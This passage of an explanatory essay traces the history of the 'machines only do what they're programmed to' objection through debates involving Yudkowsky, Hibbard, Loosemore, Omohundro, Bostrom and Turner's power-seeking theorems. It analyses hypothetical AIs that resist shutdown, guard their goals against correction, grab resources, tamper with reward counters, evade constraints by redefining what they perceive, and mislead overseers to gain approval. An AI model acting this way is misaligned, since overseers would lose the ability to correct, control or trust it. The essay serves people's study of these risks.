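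Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. If human agreement now defined happiness, he wrote, the machine could build tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" Whether the second design works therefore depends on whether "agreement" means the judgement of real people or whatever the machine's sensors record as agreement. Hibbard assumed it meant real people's judgement but did not say how to ensure that. Yudkowsky assumed that for any system that learned by reinforcement, it would mean the sensor record, and in 2003 he had called Hibbard's architecture "invariably fatal". A few examples could not support a claim that strong. Hibbard fairly objected that reinforcement learning describes a general problem and covers many algorithms, including ones nobody had yet invented, so Yudkowsky could not refute it by imagining a bad one.

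Neither man persuaded the other, but Hibbard conceded some points. He repudiated the hard-wired recognition of human emotions and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper. He also agreed that it was better to describe a machine as classifying people's emotions "in the same way humans do" than as recognising them accurately. He thought nobody could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, so a design that made friendliness more likely was about the best people could hope for. By April 2012 he was discussing the difficulty of specifying human values with Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's director, in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*.

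Yudkowsky summarized his position in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He asked whether people simply get whatever they programmed, and answered that "we get what we programmed, but not necessarily what we wanted". He still used the smiley faces as his example, and he was not worried that AIs would spontaneously come to resent humans.

### Technical and philosophical failure

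The chapter that provoked Hibbard appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), after Yudkowsky (2007) posted a draft on his website. In the chapter, he distinguishes two ways well-meaning people might build a dangerous AI.

In a *philosophical failure*, the programmers choose the wrong target, so the outcome is bad even if the machine works as they expect. Yudkowsky's example was someone who programs an AI to bring about a favourite political system, such as communism or libertarianism, sincerely believing that it will make people happy. In a *technical failure*, the code does not do what its programmers think it does, though it "faithfully executes as you programmed it", according to the chapter's definition as quoted by Loosemore (2014) in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*.

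The smiley faces are a technical failure, because Hibbard thought his code would make the machine love people. Bostrom's "false utopia", a future that might seem desirable to people now but lacks things essential to human flourishing, would be a philosophical failure. The two kinds of failure are not always easy to tell apart. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory got the high production he asked for, and one could say that he chose the wrong target or that he did not understand what his instruction would do.

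Both kinds of failure are compatible with the execution claim, because in neither case does the machine malfunction or depart from its program. The definition of technical failure includes the claim.

### "Ghosts in the Machine"

People often cite Yudkowsky's June 2008 essay *Ghosts in the Machine* against the objection, but he begins it by attacking the opposite belief. He wrote that one of the three most common reactions to Friendly AI was that a machine able to modify its own source code would simply remove any constraints people tried to place on it. Glen Finney had said something similar about seed AI in 1999.

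People who expect an AI to throw off its constraints imagine a selfish AI with a conscience added to restrain it. Yudkowsky asked of the decision to rebel, "And where does that decision come from?" He argued that it must result from a chain of causes that began with the original code. He proposed building only the conscience. If a program computes which decision the AI should make, the AI has no separate selfish part that could rebel against that program.

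Yudkowsky traced the mistake to a habit of treating programming as giving instructions to a person, and illustrated it with stories from people who had taught beginners. Some students put comments in their programs to explain to the computer what they wanted, because they could not see how else it would understand. One student, assigned a program to calculate a recipe for oatmeal cookies, told the computer to preheat the oven and mix the ingredients until smooth. Another wrote a program that printed its totals before calculating them, and thought the computer should put the steps in the right order. Yudkowsky concluded that "the program *is* the AI", and that no ghost inside the machine reviews its instructions and decides how to follow them.

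This is the execution claim, and Yudkowsky defended it as firmly as Samuel had. He extended it to what the machine learns through its senses, provided the original code determines how the machine uses that information. He also agreed with Turing that programmers need not foresee the results. The chess computer Deep Blue made better moves than its programmers could have written into it, but every move followed from their code.

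Without a ghost, however, nothing in the machine corrects the programmer's mistakes. Yudkowsky warned that an idea that seems obvious, right or intelligent to people plays no part in the machine's decisions unless something in the code leads to it. The student who expected the computer to reorder his program made the same mistake as a programmer who expects an AI to see what he really meant. One reader remarked that the student should use a functional language, in which the order of such steps need not matter. That is true and fits Yudkowsky's argument, because somebody had to design the language to work that way.

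*Ghosts in the Machine* rules out a machine rebelling for no reason, but a machine could still remove a constraint for a reason that follows from its code. Another reader of the essay imagined a robot whose makers forbid it to harm humans. They implement this as a rule against using much force whenever it sees a human. The robot can also adjust its vision software to find different objects. When a person blocks its task, it adjusts the settings until it no longer sees a human and then pushes, all while following its program. People who say that an AI will get round its constraints may therefore be right about some designs, even if they are wrong to imagine that the AI has a suppressed will.

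### Loosemore's criticism

Richard Loosemore, of Wells College in New York State, thought the idea of the literal machine was incoherent. In his 2014 paper, he attacked several scenarios together, including two he named the Smiley Tiling Berserker and the Maverick Nanny. In the Maverick Nanny scenario, a machine told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He also rejected Steve Omohundro's claim that goal-driven machines would seek resources without regard for anyone's safety. He asked how a machine could be too intelligent for anyone to stop and still believe that benevolence might require forcing people into something violently against their will.

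Loosemore thought the machine could notice its error without a ghost if programmers added code that compared its plans with what they said they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea in a 2011 paper, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains because that was easiest. Loosemore thought it odd that a machine required to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them before asking.

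He had found a real gap. If a machine is built to maximise approval, and it can obtain 60 per cent approval by changing its plan but 100 per cent by rewiring the programmers, it has a reason to rewire them. The programmers could instead make approval a condition, so that the machine may not carry out any plan until they have agreed to it as they are now. A plan to rewire them would then need their consent, which they would refuse. This is safer, but somebody still has to define what counts as a plan and as informed agreement. The machine also has to describe its plans to the programmers, and a misleading description could win their consent without rewiring them.

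Loosemore mainly objected that these scenarios depend on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". An advanced machine would know that its concepts were vague, its probabilities contained errors and its reasoning sometimes stopped early for lack of resources. Yet in the scenarios, when its programmers protested that the dopamine drip resulted from a design error, the machine replied that it did not care. He thought no coherent intelligence could tolerate such a contradiction.

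Critics replied that the machine need not think itself infallible. It may doubt all its beliefs, including the belief that a drip is the best way to raise dopamine, and revise them when the evidence changes, but its goal is not a belief. If its code makes raising dopamine the goal, the programmers' protest is good evidence that they meant something else, and the machine can accept this and still have no reason to stop. The protest would be a reason if the goal were instead to do what the programmers meant by happiness. Loosemore's argument therefore works for machines whose goals refer to people's intentions, which somebody would first have to build.

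He suggested a way to do this, which he called swarm relaxation. A system's goals, like its thoughts, would arise from a great many weak constraints that it tried to satisfy together, rather than being stated in one place. A dopamine drip might fit one constraint about pleasure but conflict with hundreds about consent, friendship and freedom, so a single badly worded goal would do less damage. He pointed out that there were about seven billion working general intelligences of the swarm kind, namely people, and none of the logical kind. This is a fair reason not to assume that every AI will resemble a paperclip maximiser. It is a weaker reason to be confident that a swarm AI would be safe, since people's constraints come from evolution and upbringing, and some people still do terrible harm.

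One reader commented on the version Loosemore posted on Less Wrong, answering that the smiley faces and the drip were only illustrations. The reader argued that engineers could probably guard against any particular failure, but could not expect to think of them all in advance.

Loosemore's most hopeful claim was that even a badly designed logical machine would notice the contradiction and rebuild itself as a swarm system, with its checking code in as secure a place as possible. In the abstract of the Less Wrong version of *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he said only that the machine would make itself less unstable and "(probably) safer". Like the people Yudkowsky had answered in 2008, Loosemore expected a machine to overrule the goals in its code, though with a better result. He too needed to explain where that decision would come from.

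## Why the objection was repeated so often

The surviving posts suggest that the objection was a minority view on the Extropians list, although someone who read Harris's and Poley's posts together might think most people there shared it. Harris once complained that he had posted his point "a million times", but this is evidence only of how often he felt he had repeated himself.

### How often list members made the argument

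The list began in 1991, and its early subscribers agreed to keep their posts private. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), thought the agreement covered all posts before 1998. The computer engineer Wei Dai then found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the same archive, which ran to 2003, so only posts from roughly the first five years are missing.

A few keyword searches of what remains found three members who plainly made the objection: Samael in December 1998, Harris in 1999 and Poley in September 2000. The anonymous question about who would program a wish for dominance came from a fourth member if Harris did not write it.

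Samael wrote that an AI "will not want anything unless it has been given a goal", except by accident, through sloppy programming. This is a large exception, since Bostrom's paperclip machine also gets its goal by mistake. Brown (1998) replied that the AI Yudkowsky was planning would create its own goals and could discard its initial assumptions if it concluded they were false. Clemmensen (1998), another member, accepted that researchers would choose the goals but expected at least one researcher to choose "enhance your intelligence".

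Samael expected programmers to give AIs strong goals that the machines would not think about. Clemmensen answered that this would work only if every researcher did it, and most would be tempted to let an AI program itself. Suppose *n* teams decide independently, and each has a probability *q* of giving in to the temptation. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With 50 teams and a probability of 5 per cent each, this comes to 92 per cent. So even if the objection is right about nearly every machine, it could be wrong about the one that matters. However, real teams copy one another and obey the same laws, so their decisions are not independent. Clemmensen also had no figure for *q*.

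Samael also had a better argument. An AI would change its subgoals to serve its overriding goal, but it would have no reason to change the overriding goal itself. Samael asked why an AI would care about its own intelligence if its programmers had made it think that painting things red is good. Bostrom used the same reasoning about final goals two months later. Clemmensen replied to Samael that the AI would need intelligence to get things painted, so more intelligence was "an obvious subgoal to just about any other goal".

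The same searches find at least eight members who expected machines to form or change their own goals, or otherwise escape control: Brown, Clemmensen, Yudkowsky, den Otter, Finlayson, Hal Finney, Leitl and Atkins. They did not share one theory. In September 1999 den Otter wrote that an AI's evolution might be fundamentally beyond human control, and said he would rather upload his own mind. Yudkowsky replied that if any of den Otter's motives survived when he became a superintelligence, programmers could use the same pattern to build a reliably benevolent machine.

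Members also knew that several roboticists expected machines to take over. Moravec's *Bodies, Robots, Minds* described robots that would gradually become more competent and independent. In September 2000 J. R. Molloy quoted a news item about Warwick, whose book was subtitled *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*. Molloy also joked that Leitl should work in the laboratory of Hugo de Garis, who was trying to build artificial brains and feared a war over them.

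The count of three against eight does not measure how common either view was. A keyword search finds only people who used the search terms, and nobody has counted the discussions of AI in which the question could have come up but didn't. Quotation also inflates the number of hits, because Samael's remark about goals appears in both Brown's reply and Clemmensen's. People seldom post to agree with something they find obvious, so silent subscribers may have sided with Harris. The sample does show that different people made the argument in three successive years, and that other members disputed it each time.

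People trying to warn others about AI also recorded the replies they heard. *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered* (Sotala, 2007) includes the complaint that a hostile AI is an anthropomorphic idea. It omits the claim that computers do only what people program them to do, but includes the opposite worry, that a superintelligence would rewrite itself to remove human tampering. Yudkowsky counted this worry among the three most common first reactions to Friendly AI, and a reader of *Ghosts in the Machine* said it was the objection he heard most. These are impressions from people whose audiences had often already read about self-modifying AI, but they count against the idea that "machines only do what you put in them" was the standard reply.

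The premise that machines need not have human drives was much more common than the full objection. In the earliest post the searches found, from November 1996, the seventeen-year-old Yudkowsky described the evolved urge that sets young challengers against the old chief of the tribe, and asked what kind of moron would program something like that into a "Power", meaning a superhuman mind. The anonymous question about dominance made much the same point three years later. But Yudkowsky went on to say that Powers would deduce the meaning of life and build their motives around it. Sotala likewise wrote that "Capability does not imply motive" to argue that an AI built to be friendly would stay friendly. Both sides accepted the premise but disagreed about what machines would have instead of human drives, so counting every statement of it as the objection would overstate how often the objection was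 made.

### Programmers' experience and the AI of the period

Many people on the lists wrote software, and programmers learn early that a computer follows its instructions. A thirty-year-old programmer who commented on *Ghosts in the Machine* said he had snorted when his brother, also a programmer, predicted that the internet would soon be sentient. Both worked with ordinary web software. He could look at the machine code, and he knew "for a fact" that no intelligence would emerge from it.

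Programmers also make the objection in places that have nothing to do with transhumanism, as we would expect if this kind of experience produces it. In *AI: Threat or panacea?*, a discussion on a programmers' forum, one participant wrote that computers "only do EXACTLY what they are told to do", so there was no threat unless somebody programmed one to make poor choices. On a mailing list for network engineers in December 2020, J. Hellenthal wrote that until programs rewrite themselves they "only do what you want them to do". Max Harmony corrected him within the hour, writing that programs have never done what people want, only what people tell them to do.

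Harmony had learned the opposite lesson from the same work. So had another reader of Yudkowsky's essay, who said he lived and breathed computers and therefore worried about machines that carry out innocent-looking instructions with "infinitely relentless and pedantic determination". Programming experience is a good explanation for the execution claim, but it doesn't explain why some programmers found the claim reassuring, since anyone who has debugged a program has seen a computer follow its instructions and do something unwanted.

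A related explanation is that people in the 1990s pictured AI as a long list of handwritten rules. Samael's remark that programs "have to be designed to _do_ something" fits this picture. Moravec said in 1993 that reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. People who watched such a robot would have had little reason to worry that it would pursue goals of its own.

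Harris and Poley fit this explanation less well. Both had written about genetic algorithms or programs, so they knew of methods other than writing every line by hand. The explanation also implies that the objection should have faded as builders moved away from handwritten rules. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported that most of the AI builders at that year's Singularity Summit in San Francisco rejected specifying every detail from the top down. Many wanted to raise an AI like a child. Sam Adams of IBM had led a project to give a machine the abilities of a three-year-old, and Ben Goertzel planned to let virtual babies learn from people in the online world Second Life. Yet in 2025 Fortnow still applied the objection to systems that learn from data.

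### Evolution and film robots

The best-documented cause is evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a product of natural selection, because list members such as Harris and Gingell cited it as their reason for thinking that machines need not have human drives. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, wrote that people must accept the competitive motives they evolved with but can design the motives of machines. On the SL4 list in 2004, Michael Wilson complained that evolution had built people "to play social games, not solve logic problems". Explaining human wants by evolution makes the objection easy to reach, because it suggests that a mind that did not evolve will not have those wants.

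But it can also lead to other conclusions. Hibbard wanted a political movement to regulate machine motives. Wilson feared that people who used evolutionary methods to fill in an AI's design would "hopelessly break" any friendliness they had given it. Human evolution is also a difficult case for anyone who thinks a creation must share its maker's aims. In February 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that evolution had instructed people to do certain things without telling them why, and that people had then won against it. Damien Sullivan pointed out that nature did not actually design people to "want children".

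Some people made the objection to correct stories about robots that resent their masters. Harris wrote his longest post after other members had brought up Asimov's laws and a novel by Jack Williamson. On the programmers' forum, the remark about computers doing exactly what they are told came right after a message linking to a trailer for *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a film about a computer that takes control of the world. Owen (1999) quoted several paragraphs of *Frankenstein* in *To Jeff Re: purpose of AIs* when he looked for the origins of the list's interest in AI.

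If this explanation is right, the objection should appear as a reply to fiction, and sometimes it does. But Samael was replying to a technical design and Poley to a book by a cybernetics researcher. People who feared AI corrected the films too. Wilson told SL4 readers that the world would not end in a fight between AIs with "pithy quotes and bullet time". He expected a brief moment of terror or, more likely, confusion.

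Not all fiction gave machines human motives. Muehlhauser's timeline includes Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) and another of his stories about overprotective machines. It also includes Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), in which a computer worm comes to seek resources and protect itself, and fakes its own death to grow in secret. In December 1998 Yudkowsky answered a proposal for a single-goal AI by quoting a novel by Eluki Bes Shahar about a machine that has "a what-it-does, not a will". Pointing out that machines lack human resentment is a good answer to *Frankenstein*, but it doesn't address overprotective machines like Williamson's.

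### Bill Joy and the defence of technology

In April 2000 *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology were more dangerous than earlier inventions because they could copy themselves, so one accident or malicious act might multiply. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research. He also quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had reprinted in a book. Kaczynski argued that people would gradually become so dependent on machines that they could no longer turn them off, without the machines deciding to seize power.

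Bill Joy's essay threatened work that many transhumanists cared about, so they had a motive to call his fears groundless. But two of the three plain statements of the objection came before the essay. The third came from Poley, who was unlikely to defend technology against Joy. In May 2000, Desp recommended a book by Poley to readers of the technology site Slashdot in *Online Book About Nano/AI*, describing it as "in the same line as Bill Joy's article".

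Readers who responded to Desp disagreed about the old saying. One insisted that technology would never be smarter than the people who made it, and others pointed to Deep Blue, which had beaten a world chess champion its programmers could not have beaten. An anonymous reader thought that a good AI would not do only what people had programmed it to do, but agreed that it would lack human motives such as sex and tribal psychology.

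The most detailed reply to Joy's kind of fear in that discussion was an analysis by Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, of the danger that tiny machines might devour living things to make copies of themselves. He calculated that the smallest plausible ones could copy themselves in about 100 seconds and, in theory, consume the earth's ecology in about 10,000 seconds (under three hours). But machines that fast would give off enough heat to be detected before they did much damage. Slower ones might need 20 months, which he thought left plenty of time to respond. Freitas recommended infrared surveillance by satellite and an immediate moratorium on building self-replicating artificial life in hardware. *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, whose author had worked in AI, argued instead that understanding intelligence would require new science, which nobody can predict. Joy feared replication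 more than rebellion, so it is not surprising that neither reply addressed the motive claim.

Critics of transhumanism have suggested a broader ideological cause. Dale Carrico's *superlative summary* (2007) complained of the libertarian dogmatism that the Extropians had passed on to the wider movement, and a correspondent agreed that libertarian ideologues were common in it. A libertarian who opposes regulation has some reason to say that machines are safe. But on the list, libertarian ideas often worked against the objection. Brown had called fixed values "mind control". *PHIL: Is it ethical to create special purpose sentients?* (1999) praised the many Extropians who championed freedom, and held that minds with broad purposes could choose their own agendas. In December 1998 Yudkowsky said it would be immoral even to make sure that AIs were kind to humans. All three assumed that a machine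 could have aims its makers had not chosen, and two thought it should.

Enthusiasts who welcomed machine successors could also defend the technology without promising that machines would obey. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* calls Moravec, Kurzweil and others "extinctionists" and quotes Moravec resenting his own "very insistent drives". In *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?*, a person who had spent time at Moravec's laboratory recalls that one researcher there expected robots to make humans obsolete in about fifty years and welcomed this.

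### New arrivals and standard texts

The same questions recur on email lists because new people keep joining. In December 1999 Jeff Nordahl asked the Extropians why anyone would want to create an AI. Owen said he had answered "knowing that a long visionary thread was bound to follow", and one did. The following September, in an argument about goals, Samantha Atkins protested that nobody should "slam" people for asking questions just because somebody had already written an answer. Both remarks show that regulars recognised familiar questions and sometimes lost patience with them.

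If newcomers kept the objection alive, it should have become rarer once members could send them something to read. *Creating Friendly AI* appeared in 2001, and none of the plain statements found on the Extropians list is later than 2000. This is weak evidence for the theory, because three people are too few to reveal a trend and members had been recommending reading much earlier. Yudkowsky ended his 1996 post with "You need to read" and a link to his own website. In 1998 Brown sent Samael to Yudkowsky's design for an AI, and Samael kept arguing for at least another six days. The newcomer theory is also incomplete, because Harris repeated the point after hearing the replies.

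The SL4 list tried to avoid beginners' questions. Its name stood for "shock level four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology a person can contemplate calmly, and Wilson dismissed a discussion of the law after the singularity as an "SL3-" topic. As expected, four searches found nobody on the list who made the whole objection, but this is weak evidence because search engines index few of its posts. Hibbard came closest in 2003, when he denied, in a reply linked from his *SIAI critique*, that minds could derive their own values from nothing, because "values can only be derived from values". Samuel might have agreed, but Hibbard concluded that people must choose the starting values with great care. Goertzel summed up that month's argument on SL4 and thought the key division was between people who expected an AI to improve itself suddenly and people who expected gradual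 progress.

Repeated questions may also have shaped the replies. In December 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that the more someone argues against a particular question, the more their attention shifts to it, "even if it's the wrong question". He thought he would have believed that superintelligence would inevitably be benevolent even if the Extropians had never bothered him about it. Testing how much newcomers contributed would require comparing the date each member joined with what that member first wrote about machine motives, which nobody seems to have done.

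## Motives that follow from almost any goal, 2008 to 2024

In 1998 Clemmensen told Samael that a machine built to paint things red would try to become more intelligent, because intelligence helps with almost any goal. Ten years later, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a general argument of this kind in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He could accept that a machine starts with only the goal its designer supplies, but he argued that other goals would follow from it, including some the designer would hate.

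### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. He claimed that, without special precautions, it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his presentation of the paper, Omohundro (2009) compared the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". By an intelligent system he meant one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. The definition applied whatever the goal was, and whether people had built the system from neural networks, genetic algorithms or theorem provers.

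Omohundro began with self-improvement. If the robot finds a better way to search for moves, it will play better in every later game, so the change is worth considerable effort. But a bad change could spoil all of those games, so the robot also has reason to study itself carefully first and to spell out any goals that its programmers left implicit in the code. Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement. If designers gave the robot a revulsion against editing its own code, it might build another machine to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer of software and improve that instead. This assumes that the revulsion covers only the act of editing. A robot that also disliked the resulting improvement would have no reason to look for other ways to achieve it.

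The argument for a drive towards rationality comes from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles for ever, spending money without ending up better off. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that is safe from every loss of this kind must behave as if it gave each outcome a numerical score, called its utility, and maximised the expected score. Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that rivals are already exploiting. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to look for all its weaknesses and remove them before they were exploited, if it could do so with few resources.

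Such a machine would also protect its utility function, the rule that assigns the scores. Bostrom had made the same argument to the Extropians list in 1999. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later restatement on Omohundro's Self-Aware Systems website, applied it even to a harmless-looking addition. The chess robot would resist an owner who wanted it to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro allowed for exceptions. A machine might delete part of its utility function if that part took up a lot of storage and would probably never matter. In a case he credited to Carl Shulman, a machine might give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals to deter attacks. A very poor machine might accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals.

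A related drive is to keep the machine's measure of success accurate. The chess robot has a register that counts the games it has won. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can stop playing and increase the number directly. But changing the register doesn't help a robot whose goal is to win actual games, so that robot has a reason to protect the register from tampering.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument that a robot would protect itself to the observation that it can't play chess when it is turned off. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, but that some people in his audiences had stood up red-faced and screamed at him.

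The nephew was right about the logic, but the robot also has to weigh how many games it would give up by resisting. Suppose its owner plans to switch it off tonight. It can play ten more games today, or spend the day trying to disable the switch, with a 1 per cent chance of success. If success would bring it 10,000 more games, trying is worth 100 games on average, so the robot tries. If the owner will scrap it next week anyway, success would bring only 60 more games. Trying is then worth 0.6 of a game on average, so the robot plays its ten games instead.

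The last drive is to acquire space, time, energy and matter and use them efficiently. More computers would let the robot search further ahead, and more energy would let it play for longer. If its goal is only about chess, nothing in that goal rules out using computers that belong to other people.

By then people had built chess programs that beat world champions, and none of them tried to protect its power supply. Like Samuel's draughts program, they choose only among legal moves, none of which affects the power supply. Omohundro's robot differs because it can act in the world, predict what will happen if somebody switches it off, and plan around that. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), on the academic blog Responsible Intelligent Systems, objected that he had described AIs of the existing kind as "goal seeking systems" for which the goal always justifies the means. That objection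 is fair for chess programs, but it has less force against the conditional claim that a machine which did seek goals in this way would have these drives.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, separated two ideas that Omohundro had conflated. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His *orthogonality thesis* is that, in principle, almost any final goal could go with almost any degree of intelligence. For example, an extremely intelligent machine might have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

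Poley and Pinker could agree with this, since both distinguished intelligence from motivation. It counts against Yudkowsky's hope in 1999 that a greater mind would find better goals by reasoning. Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who dislikes pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would obey, a machine could plan superbly and lack whatever it takes to grasp them.

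The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom noted some limits to it. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also warned in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it is easy in practice to give a superintelligence the goal one wants.

Bostrom thought people could predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour in three ways, even though it could have almost any goal. Competent designers would know what goal they had given it, and a machine copied from a human brain might inherit the motives of its original. The third way relies on the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that several instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide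 range of final goals and situations. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values, of which he named five.

| Convergent goal | Why it helps | When it may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working for its final goal. | The goal does not extend into the future, or a copy can carry on the work. |
| Goal-content integrity | A future agent will work for today's final goals only if it still has them. | Other agents can read its goals and will reward different ones, or it has a final goal about which goals to have. |
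| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions. | Learning costs more than it brings, or the agent can rely on expert advice. |
| Technological perfection | Better tools produce more of what the agent values from the same materials. | The technology costs too much to develop, or has no use for this goal. |
| Resource acquisition | Matter and energy are useful in almost any project. | The agent has no cheap way to obtain or use them, or rivals already hold them. |

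Bostrom thought that, for a software agent, keeping its final goals would in a sense be more fundamental than survival, because the agent could copy itself or move to another body. An AI with a faithful copy running elsewhere might let people switch it off, but resist if they tried to correct the goals of every copy.

Bostrom was also more cautious than Omohundro about whether an agent would try to become more rational. An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a bookmaker, but one that doesn't expect to meet any bookmakers may reasonably save itself the effort of fixing the inconsistencies. Omohundro had defined his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves designers free to counteract them, but Bostrom thought the word "drive" wrongly suggested an urge. He pointed out that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although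 doing so helps them with most of their other goals.

A modest goal may not limit how many resources a machine uses. Bostrom considered a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. It could then check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. If it maximises its expected success, it will choose a 99.99 per cent chance of having succeeded over a 99.9 per cent chance, so it checks again with better instruments. Each check adds less than the one before, but the machine continues as long as it has nothing better to do and there is no penalty for using resources. A designer could end the checking by adding a small penalty, or by programming the machine to stop once the chance of success reaches 99 per cent. Either solution depends on somebody thinking of it, which was Wiener's worry about the bottle factory.

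Bostrom also gave a warning like Yudkowsky's about the smiley faces. A machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi may cooperate with people only while cooperating yields the most digits, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence of what it would do with more power.

### Power as average attainable value

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom proved anything about how many goals have these consequences. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to do so in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They cited Pinker and Zador and LeCun's essay, among others, as raising the possibility that worries about power-seeking machines come from anthropomorphism. To test this, they studied agents with no human features.

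Their setting is the Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains machines by reward. At each step, an agent is in one of a finite number of states and chooses an action. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function *R* gives every state a number. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

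Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the most reward that an agent starting in state *s* can collect, with later rewards discounted, when the reward function is *R*. They averaged this over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

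They subtracted $R(s)$ because the agent can't control where it already is. The fraction in front converts the total into an average reward per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

A small case shows how the definition works. A cleaning robot stands in a corridor. It can switch itself off, or go through a door and then choose to settle in the kitchen, the workshop or the garden. Wherever it ends up, it stays. The robot cares only about its average reward in the long run, so the few steps on the way don't matter. Nobody knows its reward function, so the rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have no chance of happening, and by symmetry each state is equally likely to be the best:

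$$P(\text{off is best}) = \tfrac14, \qquad P(\text{another state is best}) = \tfrac34.$$

So an optimal robot avoids the off state in three cases out of four. It goes through the door because the end state it prefers is usually on the other side, not because it values existing for its own sake. With 1,000 end states instead of four, it would avoid the off state in 99.9 per cent of cases.

The power calculation leads to the same conclusion. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a robot that is off gets the average of a single draw, so its POWER is 1/2. A robot that has just gone through the door can pick the best of three draws. The expected maximum of *k* uniform draws is $k/(k+1)$, so the robot's POWER is 3/4.

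The theorem that Turner and colleagues proved does not need independent draws. It applies to any reward function, together with all the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. If the robot gets 10 for being off and nothing anywhere else, it will switch itself off. If the 10 is moved to the kitchen, the workshop or the garden, it will stay on. When the four rewards are all different, 18 of the 24 possible arrangements put the largest somewhere other than off. In general, an agent that maximises average reward will avoid settling in a given state under most arrangements, as long as it can reach at least two others where it could also stay for ever. More broadly, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many arrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller, provided the sets don't overlap in certain ways.

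"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses the video game *Pac-Man* as an example. In one position, a ghost will kill the player if he goes left, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes open. An optimal player will avoid going left under most reward functions, even though most of these are nothing like the game's actual scoring.

In the model nothing reproduces or competes, and avoiding the off state comes from the layout of the corridor. This is a serious problem for Zador and LeCun's evolutionary version of the objection.

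### What the theorem leaves out

"Most" here means most arrangements of the rewards, each counted once, but designers don't choose arrangements at random. An owner who rewards the robot for switching itself off on request has deliberately picked an unusual arrangement, and the theorem doesn't imply that this will fail. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they thought it might be hard to find one that gives no incentive for bad kinds of power-seeking.

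An action that leads to more power isn't always the best one either. In one environment they described, one action led to a state with POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with 2/3. Yet the first action was optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the others it was a detour. They also didn't show that an agent with more power would take power away from people. The robot in the garden, for example, has more options than the robot that is off, but this doesn't make anyone worse off.

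The theorem also assumes perfect agents that can see their whole world, and trained systems are seldom close to perfect. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket every week, but it would be odd to say a gambler who doesn't know that policy has the power to win. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues suggested measuring power by the policies an agent knows how to find. They wrote that their results do not mathematically prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, although they expected the main conclusions to carry over to more realistic cases.

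Turner, the paper's lead author, soon had doubts about the general approach. In September 2021 he told the podcast AXRP that maximising an objective seemed "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want in a very capable AI. He explained that an AI that maximises considers every outcome it could bring about and picks the best one according to its rule.

Turner's next paper on the subject, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, written with Tadepalli, dropped the assumption of optimality. They considered a range of decision-makers, including random ones and ones that learn from experience. They found that many are *retargetable*, meaning roughly that a change of goal can redirect them to different outcomes, and that this is enough to produce the tendency to seek power.

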